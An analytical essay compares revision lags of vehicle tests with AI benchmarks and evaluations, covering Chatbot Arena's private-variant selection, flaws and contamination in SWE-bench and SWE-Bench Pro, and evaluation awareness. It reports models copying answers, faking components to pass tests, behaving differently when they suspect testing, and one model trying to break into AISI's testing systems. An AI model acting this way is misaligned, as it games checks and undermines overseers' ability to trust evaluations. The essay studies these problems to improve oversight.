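An authority that sets its revision dates in advance doesn't have to wait for a scandal or an order. Euro NCAP revises its crash rating every three years, with one set of tests for 2026 and the next for 2029. Nobody has to prove each time that a revision is justified, and carmakers can plan their redesigns around the dates.

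Suppose an authority revises its test every three years and settles the contents a year before each revision takes effect. The wait for a new test then ranges from one year, if the evidence arrives just before the contents are settled, to four years, if it arrives just after. If evidence arrives at random times, the average wait is two and a half years. Eight of the ten completed revisions in the table took four years or more.

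This works only if someone collects the evidence. The EPA once planned to update its label deductions every year, but the surveys it would have relied on were ending. The authority also has to keep to the dates. NHTSA published a ten-year plan for its rating in December 2024, after GAO recommended realistic time frames. By March 2026, its parent department had told GAO it would propose changes to the plan.

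Even if regulators keep to a revision schedule, it sets when a test changes but not how strict it becomes. Carmakers also learn the new test in advance and can tune their cars to it. If the test enforces a binding limit, each revision is another chance to argue about that limit. The outcome does not always favour carmakers, since the EU's yearly reviews lowered its conformity factor from 1.5 to 1.10.

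### Thirteen cases and eight causes

Thirteen cases are too few to separate this many causes. The EPA or NHTSA ran nine of the tests, so a habit of either agency could look like a general rule. The causes also tend to occur together. The 2006 label, for example, had ready-made tests, a clear order and no binding limit. No case in the table has only one of these, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

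The cases are also not a random sample. They were included because someone documented a flaw, and most of them because an authority eventually fixed it. The median lag is 7.7 years for the ten completed revisions and about ten years when the three unfinished cases are included. The second figure won't change however long the unfinished cases take, because all three have already lasted longer than the median.

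The table omits flaws that nobody has discovered. It also omits most flaws that an authority fixed quickly and without a dispute, because these leave fewer documents. The EPA's quick addition of a highway test to its first mileage figures is missing only because labels were still voluntary at the time.

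## How quickly AI tests and rules have been revised

Regulators set the date from which carmakers must pass a revised vehicle test. Most tests of AI models are voluntary and have no such date, so the AI lags below run from the first public evidence of a flaw to the day the people who run or rely on the test started using a corrected version. This is a weaker end point, because developers can keep quoting results from the old test.

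### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in May 2023 and is now called Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores, and a model that scores 100 points higher than another beats it about 64% of the time. The press and the AI industry follow the ranking closely, so developers have good reason to want a high score.

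In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models. They found that some developers had entered many unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels. These developers could then see how each version scored, withdraw the weaker ones and publish only the best. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had ten between January and March.

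This practice raises a developer's score even if the variants are equally good. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is likely to owe something to luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. Four other models ranked between the two copies. A margin of 20 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10, and the highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average two standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high.

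LMArena disputed the size of the effect. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to zero as new votes came in. This is compatible with the calculation above, because more votes reduce the effect of luck. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by up to 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers had assumed the variants would differ. That objection seems right, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

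Developers also choose variants that really do score better, and whether this matters is a harder question. When Singh and colleagues entered two different candidates for the final version of a larger model, the candidates scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models in between. LMArena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant that Arena's visitors prefer may not be the best one for other purposes. In one experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a similar test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit elsewhere. LMArena replied that this test uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment does show that a developer can tune a model to this type of test, but it did not measure how far anyone had done so on Arena.

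Neither side was neutral. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard.

Llama 4 was a clearer case of test gaming. In a statement on 8 April 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that the model on the leaderboard had been customised to appeal to human voters. The operator released more than 2,000 of the contests for public review, added the version Meta had released for download, and promised to update its rules.

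### Which rules the operator changed

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with Arena's earlier announcements and its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Request in April 2025 | Arena's response |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, with no withdrawals | Not adopted |
| Set a public limit on private variants | Not adopted |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | Not adopted |
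| Show visitors the models whose scores are least certain | Partly: since July 2025, votes on frequently shown models have counted for less |
| List every retired model | Adopted from 15 June 2025 |

The last request was the easiest to meet. The researchers counted 205 models that Arena had quietly stopped showing to visitors, compared with 47 on its official list. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised a public list from mid-June, about six weeks after the paper came out.

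The operator also made a change nobody had requested in that form. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since 18 September 2025 it has marked a score as "preliminary" if the votes came from anonymous testing, until enough people have voted on the released model. LMArena had first planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. The change came about five months after the April evidence.

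New votes remove the luck from a score, but a developer still gains by picking the variant that suits Arena's voters best. It may still test several variants in private and withdraw any of them before release. Arena could change this just by editing its policy, but has chosen not to in the twenty months since the evidence appeared.

Arena has done more about the Llama 4 problem. By April 2026, a developer that let the public try a model on Arena before release had to confirm in writing that the released version would be identical, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). If the two versions differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can re-evaluate the model.

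Arena tends to fix errors faster when it finds them itself. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. One of the scores measured how often a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made no mistakes got no credit, while one that made many had more chances to pass. Arena replaced the formula on 30 September, less than four months after the launch.

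### Coding tests that rejected correct answers

SWE-bench, published in October 2023, tests whether a model can repair software. The model gets a real bug report from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, along with the code from before the fix. The benchmark then runs hidden tests, most of which the programmers wrote for the original fix. The model solves the task only if all the tests pass.

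Many of SWE-bench's tests were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that required the solution to print a warning in exact words that the bug report never mentioned. OpenAI hired 93 programmers to review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded any that at least one reviewer considered seriously flawed, which removed 68.3% of them. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified on 13 August 2024. The score of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, rose from 16% to 33.2%. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

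The old test had made models look less capable than they were, which is the worse kind of error in a dangerous capability evaluation. OpenAI was using SWE-bench as such an evaluation, to help determine whether a model had reached "medium" risk for acting autonomously under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

The repaired version came out quickly, about a month after other researchers described similar problems in July 2024. OpenAI needed the result for its own decisions and could pay for the review, and the people who built the test cooperated.

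### Models that had seen the answers

OpenAI also warned in August 2024 that models had probably seen some of the tasks during training, a problem called contamination, because the tasks came from public websites. As with the missing accelerations in the American city test, the people who published the test knew about the weakness from the start, but nobody had shown how much it affected the results.

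In June 2025, *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) reported signs that models were remembering parts of SWE-bench Verified instead of working out the answers. OpenAI stopped using the benchmark eight months later, on 23 February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models for up to 15 turns per task. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original repair or details of the task description for at least some tasks. Google's model did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

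The benchmark also still contained unfair tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers would therefore probably score no more than about 84%, unless it guessed the hidden requirements. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

The two flaws made each other worse. To solve one task, a model had to create a function with a specific name that the task description did not give. A capable model that had never seen the original fix would probably choose another name and fail, while a model that remembered the fix would pass. Near the top of the scale, the benchmark was therefore partly measuring memory.

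### A replacement that lasted four and a half months

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which had been available since September 2025. It has 731 public tasks, many of them longer than those in the older benchmark. The day after OpenAI's recommendation, an online post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 of the tasks. The audit found that many of the tests barely checked whether the software worked, and that one contained a programming mistake that would have made it reject a correct solution.

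OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. By then the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI also noted that evaluation results inform its release decisions, so flawed evaluations could misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

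The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions during the test from the history of changes stored with the code. A user had reported this leak to the benchmark's maintainers in 2025.

A repaired version followed in October 2026. Staff at Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89 (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the reported flaws. Whenever they changed a task's instructions, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor its solution had to solve the new version from the text alone.

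They also changed how the test runs. One leading model had solved 351 tasks by copying the answer from GitHub, and only 237 of those results held up once the researchers blocked the site. In the new version, models can't reach the internet, and the benchmark grades their work on a clean copy of the system. It used to grade the work on the system the model had been using, where changes outside the submitted repair could affect the result. Some models that couldn't download a missing software component had made a fake one, which passed on their own system but failed on the clean copy.

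This is test gaming, but the model does it on its own, and the developer may not know. Fining the developer would do little to stop it, whereas the change to the test did stop it.

The repaired version probably came too late to measure the best models. The top system solves 99.4% of the tasks, and even a set of 51 hard ones doesn't distinguish the top four. The new version is still useful for comparing weaker and cheaper systems. It also doesn't prevent models from reproducing memorized answers, because the tasks are older than the models.

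### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is harder to correct. A model that can tell it is probably being tested may behave better than it would in real use. A car with a defeat device similarly emits less in the laboratory, but a model can change its behavior during tests without anyone programming it to.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example from 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus remarked during a search task that someone might be testing it. In May 2025, Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models which were which. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the best model had an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC is the probability that a model rates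 a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

These figures are less certain than they look. *EvalDetectBench* found that the wording of the question affects models differently, and that a score also depends on which model produced the transcript. Being able to recognise a test when asked also differs from thinking about it unprompted. Later studies have measured other things:

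| What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a model can sort transcripts when asked (Needham and colleagues, May 2025) | AUROC up to 0.83, or 0.95 for agents |
| Whether its internal activity differs between test requests and real ones (August 2026) | AUROC above 0.7 in all six models |
| Whether it considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation (December 2026) | 96% of cases |

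The second row comes from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which warns that published reports use different metrics. The three results therefore don't form a trend. However, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were consistently better at detecting tests. A test could therefore become less informative as models get larger, even if nobody changes it, as the American city test did when cars got cleaner.

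The 96% figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. It concerns a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The figure alone doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behaviour, or that the model could tell tests from real use. If it also suspected a test 96% of the time when real users gave it work, its suspicion wouldn't help it tell the two apart. But when such a model behaves well in a test, the tester can't easily rule out that the suspicion caused it.

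So far, the main response to models recognising tests has been to add a caveat to the results. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that the model voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and that Anthropic said this made the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. Such a caveat helps people interpret the results, but it doesn't make the test any harder for the model to recognise.

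Developers have also tried to work around models' ability to recognise tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test, after which the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. This extra check gives an idea of how much awareness affects the results, but it requires access to the model's internals, and suppressing a signal may have other effects on behaviour.

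Government testers have changed how they look for a related problem, cheating. AISI built an automated monitor to detect it in its own evaluations, and treats the monitor's counts as a minimum because some attempts may escape it. In one cyberattack test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert, but AISI reported no damage. AISI's May 2026 report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as models improve, but it is closer to an official acknowledgement than to a protocol revision.

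### New versions of safety frameworks

The large developers revise their safety policies fairly often. These are the main versions up to early 2026:

| Developer and policy | First version | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | October 2024, February 2026 |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | February 2025, September 2025 |

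The gaps between these versions range from about 7 to 16 months, but they are not revision lags. A framework mostly sets out which capabilities a developer will look for and what it will do if it finds them. The tests and the framework can be revised independently. For example, OpenAI replaced SWE-bench in 2024 without waiting to rewrite its framework.

A few changes relate to flaws in testing. When Anthropic published the second version of its policy in October 2024, it acknowledged that standard prompting techniques might have drawn slightly better performance from models in some of its earlier evaluations. Such an error, like the one in the original SWE-bench, makes a model look less capable than it is. The new policy also lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six, to leave more time for each. Testing less often may produce better tests, but a flaw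 can also go unnoticed for longer.

### Laws that require a review

AI laws mostly require developers to have a testing process but let them choose the tests. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code is expected to be reviewed at least every two years. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and review it at least once a year.

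In one respect, this arrangement should make revisions faster than in the European car industry, because a developer can adopt a better test without a vote by a committee of governments. But nobody can require it to do so. The reviews also cover documents rather than tests, so a developer could update its framework every year and keep using a test that models recognise.

The EU has meanwhile delayed another part of its AI Act, the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Some of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and others from 2 August 2027. An amendment moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first original deadline.

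These postponements of 16 and 12 months lengthen the lead time of a rule that legislators had already adopted. They are not revision lag, because no one had yet applied the duties and found a flaw in them. Counting them as such would make AI regulation look worse at correcting tests than the evidence shows. But they can still delay later corrections, since regulators won't find out how well the required checks work until companies have to carry them out.

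### The lags in months

The next table covers nine flaws with usable dates. Six have been corrected, after a median of between six and seven months, compared with 7.7 years for the completed vehicle revisions. Much of that difference comes from what the revisions involved. None of the AI corrections made a product illegal or required a new laboratory, and in most cases one organisation could make the change by itself. Most of the flaws affected public benchmarks, whereas developers keep the details of many dangerous capability evaluations private, so outsiders can't tell when a flaw in one appeared or how long it lasted.

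Several start dates are debatable. Counting from OpenAI's warning in August 2024 would lengthen the contamination lag from 8 months to 18. For evaluation awareness, the table starts in May 2025, when Abdelnabi and Salem's *Linear control of test awareness reveals differential compliance in reasoning models* gave evidence that awareness changes how models respond to harmful requests. Starting with Claude 3 Opus's remark in March 2024 would add 14 months, but that remark showed only that a model had noticed a test. The end date for contamination is arguably too early, because the benchmark OpenAI switched to also had some contamination.

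| Flaw | First public evidence | Corrected version in use | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench rejects correct solutions | July 2024 | August 2024 | About 1 |
| Arena does not list all retired models | April 2025 | June 2025 | About 2 |
| Arena shows scores from private testing without a warning | April 2025 | September 2025 | About 5 |
| Models have seen SWE-bench Verified in training | June 2025 | February 2026, by switching to another benchmark | 8 |
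| SWE-Bench Pro contains broken tasks | February 2026 | October 2026 | About 8 |
| Models can look up answers during SWE-Bench Pro | Late 2025 | October 2026 | 9 to 13 |
| Models may have seen SWE-Bench Pro in training | February 2026 | None yet | 9 so far |
| Models recognise tests of their behaviour | May 2025 | None yet | About 18 so far |
| Developers can publish the best of many private variants on Arena | April 2025 | None yet | About 20 so far |

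## Whether AI evaluation can correct itself between model releases

The people who run AI tests have usually corrected flaws within months, while vehicle regulators took years. But AI developers release new products far more often than carmakers. One way to allow for this is to measure the revision lag in product generations, by dividing it by the release interval, the time between a maker's successive generations. A seven-year lag is about 1.2 generations for a carmaker that redesigns its cars every six years, while a one-year lag is four generations for an AI developer that releases a new model every three months.

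### How often the products change

Carmakers redesign the vehicles they sell in the United States every 6.5 years on average, according to NHTSA's *Technical Support Document* (2022). The average ranges from 5.0 years at Subaru to 9.0 at Fiat Chrysler. NHTSA expected carmakers to redesign about 16.5% of their American production a year from 2020 to 2029, which implies a full turnover in about six years. In 2012 Automotive Fleet reported a similar estimate from Bank of America Merrill Lynch, which put the historical replacement rate at 16% a year. The bank defines this rate as the share of a carmaker's sales volume that all-new or next-generation models will replace, according to The Autopian.

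These are American figures, but BMW, Volkswagen, Daimler and Volvo all fall between 6.2 and 7.7 years in NHTSA's data, so 6.5 years is probably a fair estimate for Europe too.

The closest AI equivalent of a redesigned car is a new flagship, the most capable model a developer offers for general use. The table excludes cheaper models, specialised models and models available only to selected partners.

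| Anthropic | Released | OpenAI | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | o3 | 16 April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 |
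| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 |

The OpenAI dates come from endoflife.date, a community-run list of product lifetimes. OpenAI's *Changelog* has the same dates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) has the same date for GPT-6.2. Most of the Anthropic dates come from the company's *Model deprecations*, which lists the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, one year after its release. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms the latest release date. The table gives only the month for Anthropic's 2025 models because the dates in their names can be a few weeks earlier than the release.

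Anthropic released nine flagship models in about 18 months, and OpenAI released nine in 19. The average gap between consecutive releases by the same developer was 2.3 months, though individual gaps ranged from 12 days to almost four months.

### The lag in releases

The ten completed vehicle revisions had a median lag of 7.7 years, or 1.2 generations. Most cars went through one redesign in that time, and about a fifth went through two. The six AI corrections had a median lag of about 6.5 months, or 2.8 flagship releases. The AI corrections took about a fourteenth as long, but more than twice as many product generations passed before they were made.

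Vehicle tests took 1.2 model generations to be corrected. To match that, the people who run AI tests would have to correct a flaw in about 2.7 months. They did so for two of the nine flaws with usable dates: SWE-bench's rejection of correct solutions and Arena's incomplete list of retired models. Matching the vehicle record would be a modest achievement, because carmakers redesigned almost every model at least once while its test had a known flaw.

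This comparison depends heavily on what counts as a release:

| What counts as a release | Average interval | Median AI lag in releases | AI lag that would match cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new whole-number generation, such as GPT-5 to GPT-6 | About 13 months | 0.5 | About 15 months |
| A new flagship | 2.3 months | 2.8 | 2.7 months |
| Any new Claude model | About 1 month | About 6 | About 5 weeks |

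AI tests have done better than vehicle tests if only whole-number model generations count as releases. Developers also control how many releases there are. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, warns that more frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. They can also make a lag counted in releases look longer. A developer that splits one improvement into three releases triples the lag, even if no test has gotten worse.

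NHTSA distinguishes car redesigns from the smaller "refreshes" between them, when carmakers may add fuel-saving technology. If every car has one refresh midway between redesigns, and refreshes count as releases, the vehicle lag doubles to 2.4 releases, close to the AI figure. Some AI flagships resemble a refresh. According to Rojas, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Other flagships are a bigger step. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, reported that Fable 5.2 performs much better than any earlier Anthropic model.

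Even changes too small for a new version number can affect test results. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug that had weakened image understanding in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. OpenAI also regularly replaces the model behind the name "chat-latest". Not every such change should count as a release, but earlier test results may no longer describe the model.

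The lag can also be measured by how much models improve during it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, and the best models have gained about 14 points a year on it since September 2024. At that rate, they gain almost eight points during a lag of 6.5 months. For comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3, which came out seven months apart, differ by about ten points. This measure doesn't depend on how a developer divides its improvements into releases, but cars have no equivalent index.

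For dangerous capability evaluations, flagship releases seem the most useful unit for measuring the lag, because a developer uses the results to decide whether and how to release each flagship model. A lag of 2.8 releases means that a developer makes about three of these decisions after the flaw in its test is public.

Counting releases across the whole industry is less useful. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts 24 flagship releases by seven AI developers in 2025, one every 14 days on average. At that rate, about 14 models come out during the median AI lag. The Autopian quotes a Bank of America forecast of 159 new car models in the United States over four model years, or about one every nine days, so about 300 would come out during the median vehicle lag. The larger number mostly reflects the wide range of cars that each company sells, and is little evidence of how well anyone revises a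 test.

### How long the products stay in use

Measuring the lag in releases also leaves out what happens to products that have already passed the flawed test. Passenger cars on American roads are 14.5 years old on average and light trucks 11.9, according to S&P Global, and owners scrap about 4.5% of vehicles a year. At that rate, 63% of the vehicles in use when a new test takes effect would still be on the road ten years later.

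Most AI models have much shorter lives than cars. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 after a year, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its release, although GPT-4 lasted more than three and a half years. Developers can also change or remove a model immediately. Volkswagen had to recall 8.5 million cars in Europe, whereas OpenAI's customers did not have to bring anything in for its image fix. Gangwar notes that government directives have already led to the withdrawal of earlier Fable and Mythos models.

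A flawed AI test affects more product generations than a flawed vehicle test, but each generation stays in use for much less time. This shorter use is an advantage, but it applies only to models that run on computers the developer controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can keep a copy and use it indefinitely.

### The optimistic argument

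The case that AI evaluation can keep up has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People find flaws in AI tests quickly.
2. New tests are cheap to make.
3. The owner of a test can adopt a new version without legislation.
4. Developers can run the new version on models already in use.
5. Therefore, corrections come in time to prevent serious harm.

Each premise is true of some AI tests. The question is whether they are true of the tests that matter most for safety.

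### Finding the flaws

Anyone with a computer and some programming skill can check a public benchmark. Evidence of flaws in SWE-bench appeared about nine months after its publication, and evidence of flaws in SWE-Bench Pro appeared after about five months. For the American city test, about 17 years passed between the public description of its design and the first measurements of what it missed.

Dangerous capability evaluations are harder for outsiders to check, because developers often keep the tasks private. They have some good reasons, since a model could be trained on published tasks, and a realistic test of whether a model can help make a weapon might help someone make one. But a flaw that only the developer can see will rarely become public.

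AI evaluation also lacks an agreed real-world result to compare with the test. Drivers can compare the fuel their cars burn with the official figure, and testers can check exhaust emissions in the same way with a portable instrument. If a test finds that an AI model can complete 30% of the steps in a cyberattack, checking that against real use would require knowing how much the model helps actual attackers, who do not report it. The developer sees only what people do with its own service, where safeguards may block the most dangerous requests. If no attacks occur, the model may be incapable, the safeguards may be working, or nobody may have tried.

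The AI lags look shorter than they are because a lag starts only when someone publishes evidence of a flaw. Without a real-world measure, a serious flaw could last for years before anyone notices it. The measured lag for the American city test had the same weakness until the EPA surveyed how people drove.

Outsiders already have some access to AI developers and their models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November release was its first since METR published a third-party report on the company four days earlier. Government institutes and private groups also test some models before release, but they depend on the developer for access and time. They can't rent an unreleased model, whereas the Dutch researchers who repeated the coast-down test on European cars could get most of the cars from a rental fleet.

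The first premise is therefore well supported for public benchmarks and doubtful for dangerous capability evaluations.

### The cost of a new test

Repairing an AI test can take much less work than revising a vehicle test. Checking the reported flaws for the repaired SWE-Bench Pro took about ten weeks of one person's full-time work. The EPA needed driving surveys in four cities and new laboratory equipment before it could test hard acceleration.

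However, the repaired version could not distinguish the best models, because the top system solved almost all of it. A test that still challenges such models needs harder tasks, which only people with scarce skills can write and check. If a test has 200 tasks, and each takes one expert a day to write and another a day to solve, it requires 400 working days. To replace the test every twelve weeks, its owner would need about seven full-time experts. A large AI developer can easily afford this, but a university group or a small nonprofit may not be able to. Testing whether a model helps people do laboratory work costs even more, because it needs volunteers, equipment and time.

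AI can do part of the work of correcting tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated check found about four-fifths as many broken tasks as a panel of engineers did, so AI should reduce the work of finding mistakes. AI helps less with deciding what a test ought to measure, and testers would have to avoid evaluating a model on a test it helped write.

Cost is unlikely to stop the largest developers from correcting their evaluations. It has more effect on who can make corrections, because when tests are expensive, few people other than the developers can test their products.

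### Changing a test without a law

The owner of an AI test can usually change it in a day. OpenAI replaced SWE-bench about a month after outsiders described its problems, without needing approval from a legislature or a committee of governments.

But owners don't always use this freedom, as the private testing on Arena and the missing oblique crash in NHTSA's rating show. An AI developer may have a reason to wait, because a stricter test of dangerous capabilities could delay a release or require safeguards that customers dislike. Carmakers and their customers gained from lenient CO2 tests in much the same way.

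Making better tests compulsory could make it harder to revise them between model releases. If a law named a specific benchmark, developers would have to keep running it after it stopped working, as European carmakers kept running the NEDC. If the law also set a pass mark, any harder test would in effect make the legal requirement stricter, as happened with cars.

*Sci2Pol* (2025), a paper about using language models to write policy briefs, reproduces a brief arguing that fixed, "one-and-done" rules suit generative AI badly because it changes so fast. The brief recommends "adaptive governance", in which governments, companies, researchers and citizens monitor the technology and adjust the rules as they learn. It draws on environmental governance, apparently as an example of regulators already doing something similar.

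The European Commission could amend the WLTP rules for vehicle testing quickly because it did not need a new act of Parliament. An AI law could likewise require developers to pass a current test and let a technical body decide which test that is. But with the diesel conformity factor, a technical committee of government representatives loosened a limit that legislators had set. A technical body can revise a test quickly only if those who want to block the change don't have enough votes to do so.

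### Retesting models already in use

A developer can run a corrected test on every model it still offers, usually within days. If a model does badly, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Car regulators can also test cars that have already been sold, but they cannot easily get millions of them fixed.

A model may leave service before its test is corrected. Suppose a model stays in service for a year, evidence of a flaw in its test appears at a random point in that year, and a corrected test arrives 6.5 months later. The model will still be in service only if the evidence appeared in the first 5.5 months, and the chance of that is 46%. For a model with 16 months of service, like GPT-5, the chance is 59%.

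Retired models are harder to test again, but it is still possible. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations* that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights, so it could test an old model again, though outsiders would need its help. Such a test might still be valuable, because if a corrected test shows that a retired model was more dangerous than anyone thought, newer models are probably more dangerous than thought too.

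Developers cannot rely on correcting an evaluation between releases if they make model weights public. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that removing a model from a model-sharing website cannot recover copies that nobody is tracking. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore needs a sound test before release.

### Whether corrections come in time

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "in time" means. If it means before the next flagship model is released, people have about 70 days to make a correction. They corrected only two of the nine AI flaws that quickly, and neither case concerned a dangerous capability evaluation in 2026, when the intervals were shortest. If it means before the affected model is retired, the chance of a correction in time is about half. If it means before anyone uses the model to cause serious harm,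 the answer depends on how soon people try, which neither the AI record nor the vehicle record can show.

Developers can also gain time by restricting access to a model until they trust the tests. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. It released Fable 5 to the public less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this kind, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Holding the model back and then building safeguards quickly can be read as an encouraging sign, but three months may be too short to fix the tests, since it is less than half the median time it has taken to correct a flawed one.

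### The pessimistic argument

Scholars of technology law use the term "pacing problem" for the worry that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. *The Moral Check* applies the idea to AI and traces it to David Collingridge's 1980 work and a 2011 book by Gary Marchant and colleagues. Collingridge argued that a technology's effects are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they are clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. *The Moral Check* describes AI capability as growing exponentially while moral deliberation falls behind, and cites revoked credentials and takedowns after an incident as examples of acting too late.

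Applied to tests, the argument has four premises of its own:

1. Models improve faster than people correct the tests.
2. The flaws that matter most take longest to correct.
3. Developers gain from leaving some flaws in place.
4. A single misjudged model could cause harm that no later correction can undo.

The first premise has good support. Developers released almost three flagship models in the time it took to correct a typical flaw, and some corrections were already out of date when they were published. However, *The Moral Check* and the older work are about governance in general, and the people who run tests may act faster than a legislature. The correction of SWE-bench in about a month shows that some of them can keep pace with releases. Better models also don't make every flaw worse. For example, a missing list of retired models matters about as much today as it did in 2025.

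The second premise is probably true, and it is the most worrying. The flaws that people corrected within two months were an incomplete list and a set of unfair tasks, which took only ordinary work to fix. Evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test has been public for about 18 months, and nobody has yet made them unable to recognise one. This flaw could affect every test of how a model behaves, while the others each affected one benchmark. It may still be fixable, since 18 months is not long for a hard research problem, and the European road test also looked technically doubtful until portable instruments improved. But researchers could tell that those instruments were improving by comparing them with a laboratory. When a model can recognise tests, an apparent improvement in its behaviour may only mean that it has got better at recognising them.

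Developers have published some embarrassing results, and OpenAI stopped recommending a benchmark on which models were scoring very well. Developers also have reasons to want accurate tests, since a company that releases a dangerous model by mistake risks lawsuits, new laws and the loss of its customers. Carmakers faced similar risks, however, and several still misjudged what they could get away with. And because much of the harm from a dangerous release can fall on other people, a developer will tend to spend less on testing than the public would want.

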